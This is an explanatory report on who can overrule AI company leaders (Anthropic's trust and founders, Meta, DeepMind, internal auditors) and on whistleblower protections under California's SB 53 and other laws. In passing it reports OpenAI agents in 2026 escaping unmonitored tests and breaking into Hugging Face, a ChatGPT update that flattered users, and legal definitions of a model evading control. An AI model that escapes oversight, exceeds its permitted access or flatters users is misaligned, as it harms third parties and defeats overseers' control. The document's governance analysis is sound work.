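Embedded evaluators have no power to stop a model, and the company can end their access, but they can give an independent account to people who do have that power. They would be much more useful if they could go directly to the Safety and Security Committee, or to Anthropic's directors, without asking an executive first. A contract that let only the directors end their access would also make it harder for a leader to remove an evaluator over an unwelcome finding.

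### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and the company's seven co-founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

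Anthropic's founders own much less of the company than they control. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven founders would together own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, and can give most of it away without losing their votes.

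Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't cast the special share's votes alone. Unless most of the founders agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share also lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It works through the board, which, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, chooses and oversees the chief executive. To stop a release that Amodei wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. Those directors would then have to order him to stop or dismiss him, and by then the company could already have released the model.

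*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation required the company to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This early notice would help the trust overrule the company's leader. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, but adds that the trust's terms were undisclosed.

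The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. In early October, four of the board's seven seats were for directors chosen by the trust, but one of the four had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. As loops points out, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over whether to overrule Amodei, he might have had the deciding vote.

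The trustees also need to understand what they are judging. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's lawyers said it brought together experts in AI and ethics. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. These trustees may be very good at noticing when an executive is avoiding a question, but they would need technical advice from someone who doesn't work for Amodei.

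Staff have a more direct way to warn Anthropic's board than to warn the trust. Under the October 2024 version of the company's safety framework, employees could anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to update the directors regularly on substantial cases. The company promised to protect employees who reported and to provide a way to take complaints about the officer to a director. But the officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, so a complaint about the founders' decisions would normally have gone to one of them first. The process was also meant for breaches, so it did not cover a tester's concern that the framework itself allowed a dangerous release.

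Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee with two members, neither of whom is a founder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The committee would be a sensible place to send that tester's concern. But Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and corporate governance committee, which companies normally reserve for independent directors.

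Nobody outside the company knows whether the trust could prevail in a dispute with the founders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the filing, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, who has read the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule it if the employees support them. Employees other than the founders are to receive shares that vote only on certain limited matters.

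This gives Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Staff who were frightened of a model could refuse to help the founders, and the trust would be safe. But if they trusted Amodei more than the four outsiders who serve as trustees, as OpenAI's employees trusted Altman more than the board, the trustees could lose even if they were right about the danger.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

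Nobody inside Meta can overrule Mark Zuckerberg for long, because he controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace any director who opposes him. A safety committee at Meta could read every warning and still be unable to enforce its decision. Anthropic's founders have a similar majority on ordinary votes, but they have to agree among themselves to use it, and they don't elect most of the board.

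The head of Google DeepMind reports to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, who could overrule him without much fear of losing his own job. Alphabet can also stop a DeepMind release without risking its survival, because it has many other products to sell.

A boss can also push for a launch instead of restraining the leader, as Sundar Pichai did before Google launched Bard, and warnings may not reach the boss. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had tried for years to win more independence from Google and failed. Independence might have protected its safety decisions from commercial pressure, but it would also have removed a check on DeepMind's own leaders.

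| Who might overrule the leader | Independent of the leader | Hears warnings directly | Can stop a release | Could survive using the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Mostly | Yes, but much of the evidence was secondhand | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | Untested |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly, as the company can end their access | Yes, if the access is broad enough | No | Untested |
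| Anthropic's trust | Mostly | No known direct route | Only through directors | Untested |
| Meta's board | No | Unclear | Not if Zuckerberg resists | Probably not |
| Alphabet's chief executive, over Google DeepMind | Yes, but with his own stake in speed | Not always, judging by Bard | Yes | Probably |

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Directors get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed internal audit as a remedy in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, which he first circulated in 2023. Large companies in other industries often employ internal auditors who report to the board, so an executive can't quietly drop their findings.

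In the usual arrangement, the people who build a product have the first responsibility for its risks. Specialist risk staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. At an AI developer, the builders might be the engineers training a model, and the risk staff might be the testers. The auditors would ask who chose the tests, whether anyone had softened the results, and what happened to the last few warnings, but would not repeat the tests themselves.

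Schuett argues that auditors could find weak practices, inform directors more accurately about the danger, and receive reports from staff who don't trust their managers. An auditor at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have asked which hacking tests ran without monitoring and who would learn of an alarm. Asking this takes no special insight into the models, and good answers might have exposed the gaps before the agents' behavior did.

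He also acknowledges that audits slow work down, that executives can win the auditors over, and that the benefit depends on whether the auditors are good enough to recognise a bad practice. His argument rests largely on experience in other industries, and nobody seems to have tested it at an AI developer. Managers ignored the Dutch auditors' warnings even though the auditors reported to someone above them, but the auditors could then take their warnings to that higher level.

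An audit can also become an empty procedure. An auditor could have confirmed that staff ran every required test on OpenAI's 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, without noticing that none of the tests measured flattery. To avoid this, auditors could pick ten past warnings at random and trace each one from the employee who raised it to the person who decided. If four had never reached that person, the directors would learn about a failure that they could not have found from a completed checklist. They would still have to act on it, and at Meta they would need Zuckerberg's consent.

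### When a founder's control protects safety

Investors sometimes oppose a leader's decision to hold back a model. Suppose a chief executive delays a profitable model for six months because of a tester's warning, and the share price falls by a third. In an ordinary company, unhappy shareholders could elect new directors, who could appoint someone more willing to release it. If the chief executive were a founder with a majority of the votes, the other shareholders couldn't replace the directors, and the founder could continue the delay.

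In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have had to sell to Musk even if they had thought him unfit to run it, because he had offered so much that their duty to shareholders required it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the company's public purpose and the people it affects. That gives them a legal reason to turn down money, and the founders' votes make it hard for investors to punish them for doing so.

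The delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 fits this argument, since shareholders could not have outvoted the founders over it. It was a mild test because the share price rose. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who spoke to the same reporter, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Experts also said that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures that benefit, so a founder could describe either a delay or a release as good for humanity.

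The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares may help a little, because it reduces what each founder would personally lose from a delay. At the $1.5tn valuation that Reuters reported in October, each founder's holding would be worth about $21bn, of which they would keep about $4bn. That is still a large stake, and a founder may care just as much about the charities that would receive the rest. The pledge also doesn't affect a founder's reputation or control, which seemed to matter most to Stockton Rush at OceanGate.

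The founders' votes prevent investors from overruling a reckless release as well as a careful delay. A company could still protect careful delays while making reckless releases less likely by requiring both the founders and an independent body to approve each release. Anthropic's structure comes fairly close to this if the trust's directors are willing to use their majority.

How much a second veto adds depends on whether the people holding it think differently from the founders. Suppose 10 of a company's next 100 models are dangerous, and the founders would stop six of those and hold back five of the safe ones. If an independent body were equally accurate but its mistakes were unrelated to the founders', the two together would stop about eight of the dangerous models and hold back about ten of the safe ones. If the body shared all the founders' beliefs, it would stop only the six dangerous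 models that the founders would have stopped anyway.

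## Legal protection for staff who report safety concerns

Directors and outside evaluators can respond to a danger only if they know about it, and staff may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for speaking up. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). A tester who reports that a model could help someone build a weapon might therefore not be protected, because the product may be legal.

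The letter asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Under its proposal, staff would try this process first, and companies would not punish anyone who went public after the process failed. The letter also asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism of them.

OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign such agreements. William Saunders, who signed the letter, told Congress that people who refused the agreement would “lose all the equity you had in the company”, according to the San Francisco Public Press. After journalists revealed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would stop using them and released most former employees from them. It also said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

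### What California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report a danger even when it breaks no law. These “covered employees” are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

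The danger must come from a “catastrophic risk”. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
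- evade the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but doesn't have to prove it. Even so, most of the warnings at OpenAI and Meta described earlier would not meet the definition. For example, staff who objected to Meta's chatbot characters feared that many children would be harmed separately, not in a single disaster.

An older California statute protects every employee who reports lawbreaking, and SB 53 greatly expanded what counts as lawbreaking at AI developers with annual revenue above $500m. These developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it. An engineer who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its framework is therefore reporting a legal violation and is protected, even without a safety role.

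Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes a possible violation of this kind. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but published none for several models. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. Because each developer decides what its framework promises, staff at a company that promises less have fewer possible violations to report.

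### How a report reaches the directors

Covered employees may take a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

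This could get a warning to the board even if a manager refuses to listen, because the manager can't legally withhold it. But the warning could take three months to get there. At OpenAI in 2026, about six weeks passed between the first sighting of agents on the internet and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a report made in late May might have reached the directors after the break-in.

If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the developer doesn't have to share it with that person but must still share it with the other officers and directors. The law doesn't expressly forbid showing it to the accused. A researcher who says that the chief executive has misjudged a risk may also not be alleging wrongdoing, in which case the chief executive would receive the report with the other officers and directors.

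LawAI points out that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a few people may use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly stop them from trying. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but to win a retaliation claim under SB 53, they must have had reasonable cause for their concern.

An employee who sues must first show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. This favours the employee, since an employer can nearly always find some fault in a person it wants to dismiss. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing it would make other employees afraid to speak.

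According to LawAI, California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1m for breaking SB 53's other rules. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* for not spelling out back pay or compensatory damages. She expects this omission to cause more litigation.

### The late amendments

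Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, officer or board member. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited this protection to employees in safety roles. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among changes made “to address opposition concerns”. Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m.

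Dropping contractors from the law's protections matters because AI companies often hire them to test models. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch note that the final law also leaves out evaluation organisations. A developer can use a confidentiality agreement to stop an outside evaluator from taking a serious concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board.

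Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would make misuse of the law more likely, and that developers had a real interest in protecting their trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a bold step to protect people who report unsafe practices that may be legal. He said he knew of no earlier law that did this, but the newspaper found that federal aviation, car and railway laws already did, and that they covered contractors.

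Gandhi's concern about secrets is reasonable, but it better supports limiting who may receive reports than who may make them. A contractor can tell the attorney general about a dangerous model without revealing anything to a competitor.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before anybody is hurt, because the statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk. A San Francisco Public Press comparison of several laws therefore goes too far in saying that SB 53 offers no protection before harm occurs. Several kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition mainly determines which employees are covered.

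### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect those models better throughout development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state had said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

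In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the head of a company that sells AI control systems said the changes could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the monitoring. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

There is no sign that legislators adopted the changes before their session ended on 31 August. In September the governor's office told Mission Local only that SB 53 “was designed to be updated”. In November *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needed.

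The published request doesn't mention whistleblowers, but it would have helped them. If the law required monitoring during tests, any employee could report an unmonitored test as a violation.

### Protection outside California

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the general approach of California's SB 53, and both take effect at the start of January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Staff in both states already have legal protection. New York relies on its existing labour law, which protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois has had a similar rule for employees since January 2025. Both states' protections cover more people than California's, and neither requires a danger to 50 people.

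In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has its own reporting channel. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and can protect people who go public when danger is imminent. But it mainly covers breaches of the law, so a dangerous practice that the AI Act allows may fall outside it.

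The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors. Luskin says that they would only need to report in good faith, and that companies could not force them into private arbitration. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Who it protects | Covers dangers that break no law? |
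|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Yes | Employees in certain safety roles | Yes, if catastrophic |
| California's general law | Yes | All employees | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Yes |
| Illinois's general law | Yes | Employees | Yes |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Yes | Employees, former employees, contractors and others | Mostly not |
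| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No, a proposal | Employees, former employees, contractors | Yes |

### Whether protection changes what firms do

Most research on whistleblowing concerns fraud. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had exposed 17% of them. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different responsibilities.

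Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where a whistleblower can claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. The researchers found no comparable increase in employee reporting after Congress strengthened whistleblowers' protection against dismissal in 2002.

Employees rarely won cases under that protection. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that in its first three years they won 3.6% of the cases decided by government investigators and 6.5% of those decided by administrative judges. Some of the claims were surely weak, but he also blamed narrow readings of the law. SB 53's undefined terms could also be read narrowly.

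Rewards may also deter wrongdoing. Since 2011 the US securities regulator has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in 2022 that this programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the companies it affected by 12% to 22%.

None of the AI laws in the table offers rewards for reporting. Even if SB 53 did, a reward of 30% of its maximum penalty would be $300,000, which may be less than a year's pay for a senior AI researcher. It is also easier to prove accounting fraud than to prove that a model is dangerous, because investigators can compare the accounts with the bank records.

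Some evidence also supports internal reporting channels. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million reports that employees made through their companies' own systems. Companies that used these systems more had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both receive more reports and be sued less.

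Nobody has comparable figures for AI safety. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people responded. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of reports from covered employees, which should provide the first official information on these reports.

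### One warning under SB 53

Suppose a safety researcher at a large California developer discovers that hacking tests are running without monitoring, and has good evidence of it. Although she is a covered employee, her protection depends heavily on whether the company's safety framework promises such monitoring.

| What she does | If the framework promises monitoring | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
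| Tells her manager | Protected | Protected only if she reasonably believes the gap creates a catastrophic danger |
| Uses the anonymous channel | Protected | The same |
| Tells the attorney general | Protected | The same |
| Tells an outside evaluator | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Tells a newspaper | Not explicitly protected | Not explicitly protected |

Without that promise in the framework, she would have to argue that unmonitored agents could cause a disaster large enough to meet SB 53's definition. If she thought only that they could break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did, she might have no protection, even though the concern is serious. The fourth row would matter to anyone in the position of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, two of whom said the company had objected to their contacts with outside organisations.

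Suppose she uses the anonymous channel, and the company investigates, sends her monthly updates, and shows her report to the directors. The chief executive reads it, decides that monitoring would slow the tests too much, and continues without it. If the framework doesn't address monitoring, the company has probably complied with SB 53. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken.

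If the framework does promise monitoring, the company risks a penalty of up to $1m. In the opening worked example, the leader weighed a $25m benefit from delay against a $30m cost. Even if a $1m fine for continuing were certain, it would raise the benefit of delay to only $26m, so the leader would still continue.

A leader who dismisses warnings can undo the effect of legal protection on staff. Suppose a researcher values getting a danger fixed at $500,000 and thinks her report has a 10% chance of achieving that, so reporting is worth $50,000 to her. If she also sees a 30% chance of losing a job worth $300,000, her expected loss is $90,000 and she stays silent. Legal protection that cuts that chance to 10% lowers her expected loss to $30,000, so she reports the danger. But if the leader has dismissed the last few warnings and she now puts her report's chance of success at 5%, reporting is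 worth only $25,000 to her and she stays silent again.
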